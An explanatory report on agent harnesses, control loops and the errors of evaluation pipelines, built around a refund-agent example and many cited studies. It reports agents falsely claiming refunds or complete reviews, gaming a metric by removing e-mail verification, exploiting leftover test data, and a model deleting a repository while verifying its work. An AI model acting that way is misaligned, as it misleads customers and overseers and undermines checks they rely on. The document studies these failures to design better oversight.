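Training with more information also made the models more robust to changes in the tools. Under the better of two training methods, switching to the five replacement tools cost the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the rich harness 17.3 points, from 86.9 to 69.6 percent, while the one trained in the sparse harness lost 47.8 points. Under the other method, the model trained in the sparse harness scored 2.7 percent, below the 13.5 percent it had scored before training.

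The main experiments took about 1,800 hours on H200 graphics processors. They covered only small models and took the list of valid tools from the simulator, a source that a builder working with real websites or databases wouldn't have. Within those limits, the results support designing the harness before training the model.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, went further and tried to make the specialised harness unnecessary. They used a coding agent to develop a harness for each of three kinds of task. Then the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted training tasks in a minimal harness that provided only a command line. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked every response against the specialised harness's written rules before the minimal harness executed it. It let sound responses through and replaced faulty ones with the smallest correction that followed the rules. The researchers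 trained Qwen3.5-9B on the accepted responses and then removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness.

| Tasks | Untrained, minimal harness | Untrained, specialised harness | Trained, minimal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using several simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
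| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

Training worked best where the harness had mostly supplied procedures, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. In chemistry, the specialised harness also supplied knowledge about reactions and a program that checks formulas, and the trained model gained only part of that benefit. The training data came from 1,269 usable runs in which a strong model reviewed each step, and this review made the chemistry runs take 2.4 times as long. The trained model used 27 to 87 percent fewer input tokens per task than the untrained model did in the specialised harness. The figures in the table come from models trained separately for each kind of task. A single model trained on all three averaged 35.8 percent.

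### Whether training will make harness work obsolete

These results support the argument that builders are doing work that the next model will make unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed the context resets that its predecessor did, and old rules can even reduce a newer model's performance. Ye and colleagues developed a specialised harness for simulated apps with the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. When they put GPT-5.6 Sol into it, the model's score fell slightly, from 96.4 to 94.6 percent. A builder who adds a rule after every mistake and never removes one may end up with a harness suited to a model they no longer use.

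The usual reply is that some of the harness has to remain. NeuronFeed's *lilian weng maps harness engineering as path to ai self improvement* quotes the researcher Lilian Weng as arguing that models may absorb many improvements, but people will still have to specify goals and context. Guo and colleagues also expect training to change how work is divided between model and harness, but not to remove the harness.

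*Harness-Zero* shows why training can't replace enforced permissions. The spreadsheet harness had used code to protect cells that already contained data. After training, the model protected them without that code in 24 of the 26 tasks where Ye and colleagues checked for this. It also avoided repeating failed calls, which code had previously prevented, in 22 of 31. That may be good enough for keeping spreadsheets tidy, but training, like a written rule, makes the behaviour likely without guaranteeing it. Permissions exist for the cases in which the model gets it wrong, so they have to work whatever the model does.

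The model can't take over isolation or logging from the harness. Its weights can't disconnect a computer from a network or withhold a password that is already in the context. The model keeps nothing between calls, so any lasting record has to be stored outside it. Auditors also need a record that doesn't depend on the model describing its own actions correctly.

This reply applies to only part of what builders now call harness engineering. Much of the effort today goes into edit formats, reminders and step-by-step procedures, which better models may well need less. The refund limit would stay in the code even for an excellent model, but it takes only a few lines.

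## The control loop: checking, retrying and stopping

When `process_refund` rejects a payment of 140 dollars, the control loop determines whether the model gets another call, what it reads before that call and when a member of staff takes over. Every agent has a loop, even if its builder never designed one, because some code has to start the next call and end the run. In Codex, the model in effect judges whether the work is finished, because any message without a tool call ends the run.

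### A loop in code

The sketch below extends that basic cycle with a step limit, a check and a rule for giving up. For simplicity, it treats every message without a tool call as an attempt to finish, although a real support agent can also send such a message to ask the customer a question.

```
def run(task):
    context = [task]
    failed_checks = 0
    for step in range(30):                    # step limit
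        reply = model(context)
        if reply.has_tool_call:
            result = execute(reply.tool_call)
            context += [reply, result]
            if same_call_and_result(context, times=3):
                return "stalled"
        else:                                 # the model tries to finish
            problem = check(reply, payment_records)
            if problem is None:
                send(reply)
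                return "success"
            failed_checks += 1
            if failed_checks == 2:
                return "blocked"              # a person takes over
            context += [reply, problem]
    return "exhausted"
```

The control loop calls the model again after a tool result or a failed check. In an agent that handles refunds, for example, the check compares the agent's closing message with the payment records, and the harness sends the message only if they match, so that customers aren't told about refunds that were never issued. If they don't match, the model gets one more attempt, and if that also fails, the case goes to a member of staff.

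The feedback after a failed check, like a tool's error message, should identify the problem, for example "The message promises 80 dollars, but the records show no payment". *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) varied only this feedback and found that structured feedback led to better repairs.

The names of the end states follow *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, which also lists a "no-op" for runs with nothing to do. Its main rule is that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a step limit, a spending limit and a test for lack of progress. The sketch has no spending limit and would need one for long runs.

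### What checking buys

With a 1 percent chance of error per step and no checks, only 37 percent of 100-step runs are free of errors. Suppose a check after each step catches 90 percent of errors, and the harness then allows one retry with the same 1 percent chance of error. The check misses errors in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all steps, and in another 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009 it catches the error but the retry also goes wrong. The error rate per step falls to 0.00109, or about 0.11 percent, so about 90 percent of 100-step runs (0.99891¹⁰⁰) are free of errors.

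Nearly all the remaining errors are ones the check missed, so a second retry would add almost nothing. A better check would help more; if it caught 99 percent of errors, about 98 percent of runs would succeed.

The table shows what happens under less generous assumptions.

| Assumptions | Error per step | 100-step runs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% |
| The check catches 90% of errors, one retry | 0.11% | 90% |
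| The same, but it also rejects 10% of correct steps, and the agent redoes them | 0.21% | 81% |
| The same, but redoing a correct step spoils it one time in ten | 1.10% | 33% |
| The check catches 90%, but 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible | 1% in those 5, 0.11% in the rest | 86% |
| The check catches 61%, and the agent repairs 49% of those | 0.70% | 50% |

The last row uses rates that Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured for ten models on command-line tasks. They rebuilt the first complete solution from each run in a fresh environment and graded it with the official tests. The agents checked their work in more than 99 percent of runs, but they detected only 61 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those. About half of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were wrong. These rates describe whole solutions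 rather than single steps, so the 50 percent is only an illustration. Work after the first complete solution still raised accuracy by 25 points on average.

### False alarms and harmful repairs

The 10 percent rate of false alarms in the table is realistic, since the agents in that study passed about 90 percent of correct solutions. False alarms also raise the number of retries from about one per 100 steps to about 11. The larger danger is that an agent will change something that works when told to repair it. *Vestrum* (2026), which describes a program that improves harnesses automatically, reports a test in which an agent rechecked every final answer against the original files. The agent rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five wrong ones and breaking nine right ones. An earlier check, made when the agent saved a note, repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined.

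*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop repairing. Let *b* be the probability that the current version is right, *α* the probability that a repair fixes a wrong version, and *β* the probability that it breaks a right one. Another repair changes *b* by (1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*, which is positive only while *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). If repairs fix half of the wrong versions and break a tenth of the right ones, the loop should stop once *b* exceeds 83 percent.

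In a stress test with deliberately unsuitable prompts, five compulsory repairs lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70 to 12 percent. In a favourable setting, five repairs raised it from 74 to 87.5 percent. The models were small and old, so repairs probably do less damage with current agents, but no fixed number of repairs would have suited both cases. Estimating *b* requires a check that can tell correct answers from wrong ones. When the check can't do this, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the earlier version unless the new one wins by a clear margin, such as five more votes out of eight.

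### Checks that share the agent's mistakes

Two independent checks that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss only 1 percent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that if both checks tend to miss the same errors, the combined figure stays close to 10 percent. For example, an agent that misreads a refund limit of "100 dollars in total per order" as "100 dollars per payment" could write a test that approves two 60-dollar refunds on the same order.

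*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 incorrect programs for engineering calculations. Agents had checked each program before submitting it. In 71 cases, the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared a mistake or an untested assumption. Kimi K3, for instance, misinterpreted a material property in both the program and the expected results.

Starting the checker with an empty context helps with some of these blind spots. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), such a checker found more planted faults than the tests written by the agent that had built the software. Often the agent had programmed a subtle interaction correctly but not tested it, so its tests missed the fault when the researchers broke that interaction. A checker using another company's model found fewer faults than one using the agent's own model. However, the agent made no mistakes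 of its own in these tasks, so the experiment did not test whether a different model is better at catching a misunderstanding that two copies of one model would share.

In the table, five irreversible steps cut the success rate from 90 to 86 percent. Before an irreversible step, either a check has to run, like the limit in `process_refund`, or a person has to approve the action.

### Anthropic's separate evaluator

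In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways its coding agent failed to build large applications. The agent tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application was working and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a list of features, each marked as failing. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features. Each later session made a limited amount of progress and recorded it in a progress file and the version history. The list gave the agent a definite condition for stopping instead of a general impression of progress. That condition depends on the agent marking features honestly, so the file format also mattered. According to a conference talk published by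 AI Engineer (2026), the team chose JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

Agents also praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and a separate evaluator tests it by clicking through the running application in a browser. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree on written criteria, and the stage fails if any score falls below its threshold.

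Even when it was separate from the generator, the evaluator needed tuning. In early runs, it found real faults but classed them as minor and approved the work. An engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its prompt. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator criticise its own work.

To compare the system with a single agent, the engineer asked both for a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took 6 hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan, a blogger who summarised Anthropic's results. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though a wall blocked the way in one level. Each was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator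 contributed.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Building a music program then took about four hours and cost $124, and the evaluator still caught serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone.

### Experiments that change only the checking

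In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of checking. They tested 17 designs with seven models on parts of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified. Agents ran a recognisable check on only 6 to 14 percent of their edits before editing again or finishing, so there was room for improvement.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
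|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the system prompt to verify the work | +3.3 points | +3.9 points | 1.08 and 0.94 times |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish (3 versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 and 1.48–1.56 times |
| A separate critic with an empty context (4 versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 and 1.00–1.04 times |

The instruction is a prompt change, while the other designs change the loop. The critic could run programs in the agent's workspace but couldn't edit the agent's work, and it returned its findings to the agent for repair. The critic gave the most benefit for its cost, probably because its findings identified the faults, whereas after a rejection the agent had to search for them.

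Results vary widely around the averages. The critic design that gained most on Terminal-Bench gained least on SWE-bench Verified, and one way of asking for a final recheck lowered Kimi K2.7 Code's score on Terminal-Bench by 7 points. Checking can also do damage directly. When Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work, it deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost a deployment script and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction.

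*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) varied what the evaluator could see. In each run, an agent made six changes to a website to increase sign-ups from simulated visitors, starting from 33 sign-ups. An evaluator accepted or reversed each change. The table shows averages over three runs per evaluator.

| Basis for accepting a change | Accepted changes that didn't help | Best number of sign-ups | Final number |
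|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0%, by design | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. On another task, where the files themselves showed whether a change met the requirements, the same model accepted no useless changes. This small pilot suggests that giving the judge access to the evidence, which for the refund agent is in the payment records, helps more than choosing a stronger judge.

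### Outer loops and loop engineering

An outer loop applies the same decisions to whole runs and is triggered by a schedule or an event. Osmani describes one in the June 2026 post that named loop engineering. Every morning, an agent reads the previous day's test failures, the open bug reports and recent changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth acting on, one agent drafts a repair in a separate copy of the code and another reviews it. The loop submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change for people to review, and leaves anything it can't handle in Osmani's inbox. The file also records what the agents have tried, so the next morning's run can continue from there.

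By then, developers no longer had to write such programs themselves. Lulla and colleagues report that Claude Code gained a `/loop` command for recurring work in March 2026, Codex gained goals with checkable conditions in April, and Claude Code added `/goal` in May. With `/goal`, a second model checks the user's condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition is not met.

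Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns that this second model reads only the conversation and doesn't judge the quality of the work. In his example, he therefore asks for a particular performance score "as shown by the Lighthouse CLI output", so that a measurement appears in the conversation. He also tells the agent to stop after two turns without improvement or after ten turns in total.

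From the start, Osmani warned that token costs vary widely and that an unattended loop makes mistakes with no one watching. Even with a separate checker, he wrote, "done" is "a claim and not a proof". He also warned that developers may stop understanding code they didn't write, or accept whatever the loop produces. He later came close to doing the latter himself, when he asked an agent to find features in competing projects and draft them for his own. He read the agent's research but not its code, and almost published changes that would have made the project more complicated for little benefit.

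Lulla and colleagues found no systematic support for the claimed benefits of outer loops. The claims rest on reports such as the payment company Stripe's figure of 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week. Lulla and colleagues confirmed a loop in 217 repositories, and 180 of these ran it mainly in response to events, mostly to review pull requests automatically. One loop for repairing failed builds reportedly used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Developers also warned that nightly loops can produce more changes than a team can read, which turns human approval into a formality.

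*LoopsBench* (2026) compared four kinds of outer loop on long programming tasks. The most successful resolved 24.1 percent of the tasks, while the loop that restarts the agent with the same prompt and an empty context resolved 7.8 percent. The comparison included loops built into Codex and Claude Code, which use different models and harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to the loop alone.

### How loops fail

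An agent that finishes too early often reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, the agent falsely told the customer that it had done something, such as paying a refund. The figure was 3 percent for telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result. Models that read the conversations rarely spotted the false claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of these models scored above 0.65, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks.

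Agents also exaggerate how much they have checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A builder can avoid relying on such claims by having the harness record which files the agent opened.

Repeating a useless action is easier to detect. *DeLoop* (2026) defines such a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result, and reports that the coding agent OpenHands treats four in a row as being stuck. Osmani would stop at the third. Either rule has to exempt calls that wait for something, such as checking whether a payment has cleared. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4 percent of its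 runs. Some agents recover without help, but less often on hard tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models navigate between Wikipedia articles, Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62 percent of its loops on easy tasks and 10 percent on the hardest.

This rule does not catch an agent that keeps trying slightly different things without making progress. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a session in which GPT-6.1 Sol had spent eight hours reproducing an existing program. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original concerned the colouring of code, although only one of the 173 failing tests did. It passed no more tests at the end of that hour than at the start. Two new sessions that started from the same code compared many more features and made progress within half an hour. On two other programs the old session kept improving, so a restart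 is best reserved for runs that have stopped improving.

Step limits keep agents from revising endlessly. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error when an agent reaches a maximum number of turns, and the LangChain framework warns that removing its limit may cause infinite loops. A limit caps the length of a run but may leave the agent with a worse version than it had earlier. An engineer at Anthropic sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one, so the harness should save each version. Some agents carry on even after reaching the goal. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 simulated physical tasks, but in 201 of them it never reported doing so and mostly kept moving around.

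Finally, an agent can satisfy the check without doing the task. Park and Choi's agent raised sign-ups by removing the step that verified visitors' e-mail addresses, so some of the new users might not have been real. The stronger model had rejected this change for that reason, which shows that a measurement and a judge can catch different faults. Park and Choi also cite *SpecBench*, in which the gap between coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests grew steeply as tasks got longer.

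Hiding some tests from the agent makes this harder, but having a model review the code cannot replace good tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong code and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* adds that no check can show that software is correct if nobody clearly specified what it should do. If the refund agent's check requires only that every complaint be marked "resolved", the agent can pass by marking them all resolved without paying anyone.

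## Evaluation pipelines and the errors they make

Evaluation improves reliability only when the builder acts on the results, by shipping one version of the agent and holding back another. Unlike a check inside the loop, it can't correct a run in progress. If the evaluation is wrong, the builder may ship the worse version or spend weeks repairing a fault that the agent doesn't have.

### From a complaint to a regression test

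Suppose the refund agent's payment tool has no limit yet, and the shop's accountant finds an order on which the agent paid 60 dollars on Monday and another 60 on Thursday. The builder turns this failure into a task:

```
task:      second refund on the same order
start:     one kettle, price 140 dollars; Monday's refund of 60 on record
customer:  played by a model; asks for another 60 dollars
graders:
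  payment records:  refunds on the order add up to exactly 100 dollars
  tool calls:       the identity check succeeded before any refund
  closing message:  promises 40 dollars and no more (a model reads it)
trials:    10
```

Whoever writes the first grader has to decide whether the agent should pay the remaining 40 dollars or hand the case to a member of staff, which nobody had decided before. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and advises making everything the graders check clear from the task description. If the shop's policy doesn't mention partial refunds, an agent that hands the case to a person would fail because the task is underspecified.

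The builder then writes a *reference solution*, a known way to pass all the graders. Here it is a short script that checks identity, refunds 40 dollars and sends a confirmation. If the script fails, the task or the graders must be at fault. It is also useful to check that the graders reject the actions the agent took on the real Thursday.

On its own, a task of this kind can make the agent too strict, since an agent that refuses every second request would never overpay. The suite therefore needs another task in which the customer has had no earlier refund and should get the full 60 dollars. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app, and its tests had to cover both questions that needed a search and questions that Claude could answer from existing knowledge.

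Every trial has to start from a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise a correct first trial would bring the order's refunds to 100 dollars, and every later trial would begin with nothing left to refund. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

The builder runs the old version of the agent first. If it passes all ten trials, the task doesn't reproduce Thursday's failure. Once a repaired version passes reliably, the task joins the *regression suite*, which tests things the agent can already do and should score close to 100 percent on. Anthropic keeps these tasks apart from *capability* tasks, which start with a low pass rate and show whether the agent is learning to do something new. A capability task that the agent has mastered can move to the regression suite.

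A rule that blocks every change after a single failed trial would be too strict. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99 percent of the time, it has only a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of passing them all in one run, so the rule would block about four in ten harmless changes. Mullen and Gunderman recommend running the tests in batches and tracking the overall pass rate over time. A single failure should still block a change when the test checks a rule that protects money.

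After the release, the builder watches real cases. A daily query for orders with more than 100 dollars in refunds would catch the old failure if it came back. It would miss customers whom the agent wrongly turned away, because they received no refund. Complaints reveal some of those cases. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, also suggests using a small, cheap model to pick out unusual conversations from those that no person has read. The builder can turn each new kind of failure into another task. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures a good start.

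### Code, model and human graders

The three graders in the example do different work, and a person may have to settle what they can't.

| Grader | What it suits in the refund agent | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Adding up the refunds in the payment records | Rejects a valid result in an unexpected form |
| Model | Judging whether the closing message explains the partial refund | Gives different verdicts on the same message, or misses a false claim |
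| Person | Deciding whether a customer's story justified a refund | Works slowly, costs a lot and may disagree with other experts |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where the task needs more flexibility, and with people mainly to check the model graders. To calibrate a model grader, the builder asks experts to judge a small set of runs and compares the model's verdicts with theirs. The disagreements are more informative than the rate of agreement, because they often show that the scoring instructions are vague or that the experts never agreed on what counts as success. Anthropic also lets the grader answer "Unknown", and it grades each aspect of quality in a separate call so that a friendly tone can't make up for a wrong amount.

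A model grader consists of a model and a prompt, and changing either can alter an agent's score even if the agent is unchanged. The builder has to record the versions of both and recalibrate the grader after each change.

Graders can score the outcome or the steps the agent took to reach it. Anthropic prefers to score the outcome, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't foresee. In one airline task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure.

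For the refund agent, though, part of the path is required. An agent that pays 40 dollars without checking identity leaves the same payment record as one that checks first, and only the tool calls show the difference. The grader shouldn't check the whole sequence of calls, however, since it makes no difference whether the agent looks up the order before or after the identity check. Mullen and Gunderman check for a particular action when a simple task has one good solution, and use looser checks on the outcome when a complex task has many. Path checks also help with diagnosis, because a failed test for one action points to a cause more directly than a drop in an overall score.

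### CORE-Bench: from 42 to 95 percent

Faulty graders are hard to notice because their verdicts look like ordinary failures. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the maintainers of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, ran it in their own harness, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42 percent. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them that the model did far better in Claude Code and that some of the grading was wrong. Their account from December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the two causes:

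| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Original harness and grading | 42% |
| Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent | 78% |
| The same run after regrading 8 tasks and removing 1 | 95% |

The regrading error came from the range of accepted answers, which the maintainers had calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code to allow for random variation. When the three runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so even a small rounding difference counted as wrong. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader required 96.124991. Other tasks could reasonably be read in more than one way, but the grader accepted only one reading. The removed task depended on a dataset whose web address no longer worked.

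None of this mattered much when the best agents solved about 20 percent of the tasks, because few got far enough to give a correct answer in the wrong form. The maintainers found that automatic grading worked up to roughly 80 percent and that they had to check the rest by hand. A benchmark can become less accurate as agents improve, even if nobody changes it.

The harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points, but that share holds for one model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44 to 62 percent with the switch to Claude Code. The maintainers regraded only the Claude Code run by hand, so the harness's share might change if they regraded the CORE-Agent answers the same way.

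### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by models and attempts to cheat the tests before its release in November 2025. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still reported defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the release. In 8, the task allowed too little memory, time or processing power. Some tasks had more than one defect.

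In their pipeline, one model gathers the task's files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints, and a second model proposes a diagnosis and a repair. A program then rebuilds the task and runs the reference solution, and maintainers decide what to change. The models flagged 20 of the 28 tasks on the final repair list and 15 others that the maintainers left alone, so human review was still necessary.

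The researchers ran 19 combinations of model and harness on the old tasks and on the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Five tasks accounted for about 63 percent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On one of them, which asks for a file that works as both a C and a Python program, the average pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Some repairs lowered scores. The pass rate on a document-formatting task fell from 53 to 37 percent because a broken setup had left the old tests without a correct version to compare against, so they had accepted wrong answers.

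The ranking barely changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved by more than three places. The old ranking is therefore good enough for someone who only wants to know roughly which agents are strong. It is less useful to a builder comparing two versions of one agent, because such versions usually rank close together, and the agents that changed places were close neighbours. The defects also wasted money. In the conference version of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculate that 28.8 percent of the tokens in failed attempts at the changed tasks went into work that the repaired tests accept.

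When a task's instructions and tests don't match, a maintainer can fix either one. The company Z.ai, which had audited the same benchmark earlier, usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because a new sentence in the instructions can reveal part of the answer.

### Tests that reject correct code

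When every agent fails a task, evaluators should first suspect that the task is faulty. Anthropic treats a pass rate of zero over many attempts as a likely sign of a broken task, and *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) adopted the same rule for quality control after unanimous failures exposed several faulty specifications. It adds that someone still has to inspect the task, since all the agents may share a blind spot.

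OpenAI applied a version of this rule to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails.

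A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's release notes. A rising score on such tests may therefore mean only that newer models were trained on more of the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a bug. To pass them, the operator "is not one of" has to return false for a value that is not in the list.

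Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, had a model judge solutions to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the official tests had rejected 24 percent of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong ones. If those rates held for every agent, one that truly solved a share *p* of the tasks would score 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*). A perfect agent would score 76 percent, and an improvement from 80 to 90 percent would appear as 62.5 to 69 percent. The sample is small and Datacurve has an interest in the result, but the formula shows how a noisy grader can shrink the differences between agents as well as lower their scores.

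### Graders that never ran, and one that graded itself

Coding benchmarks have received most of the scrutiny, but two recent audits concern simulated customer service. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined results that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard published for τ-bench's airline tasks. Across nine models, a general-purpose harness trailed one written for the benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involve the airline's database. Readers could easily take this gap to mean that general-purpose harnesses are worse at this work.

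The grader in τ-bench runs only when a conversation formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for that reply, so the grader scored only 51 percent of its conversations and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. The grader scored 98 percent of the other harness's conversations. When Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records, the general-purpose harness rose from 30 to 43 percent and tied with the other harness. Much of that gain came from tasks that only required leaving the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the score still rose from 28 to 33 percent, and in each of the 23 newly passed conversations the agent had made the required change itself.

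Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an error in the opposite direction. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it and leaves the result there. This is harmless unless the database is read again, but Chen's evaluation harness scored each conversation a second time after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. It is as if the refund agent's grader entered the correct 40-dollar refund in the payment records and then marked the agent correct because the refund was there. When Chen replayed the agents' own actions in a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 conversations fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, and this variation changed which agent ranked first.

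### Memory and time limits

An evaluation can have sound tasks and graders and still give different scores on different machines. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and one harness and changed only the computing resources. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment. The system reserves a set amount of memory for the container and kills it if it exceeds a limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the figure in the task's specification, so even a brief spike above that figure could end an attempt.

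| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specified amount as a strict limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Limit at three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the specified amount prevented crashes but rarely produced a success, because most of the agents that crashed were already heading for a wrong answer. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory before the model has written any code for the solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and succeed either way. Any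 memory limit therefore favours some models over others.

Increasing memory fivefold raised SWE-bench scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust gaps of less than 3 points between agents unless the setups are known to match. By that standard, Meta-Harness's gains of about 2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are weak evidence of improvement.

Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. When the limit was 32 times as long, the gap nearly disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's lead had come mostly from speed, which is useful to users but doesn't show that it can solve harder problems.

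Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, adopted Anthropic's method. The maintainers ran the tasks with spare resources and then chose limits that don't affect the results. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, including two that all the newest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports 66 tasks in this version, and Snorkel AI already lists results for version 4.1.

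The version number now indicates whether old results can still be used. If the first digit changes, old results are no longer comparable and agents have to run again, for example because a task or its memory limit has changed. If the second digit changes, only the graders have changed, so regrading the saved attempts is enough. If the third digit changes, old scores remain valid.

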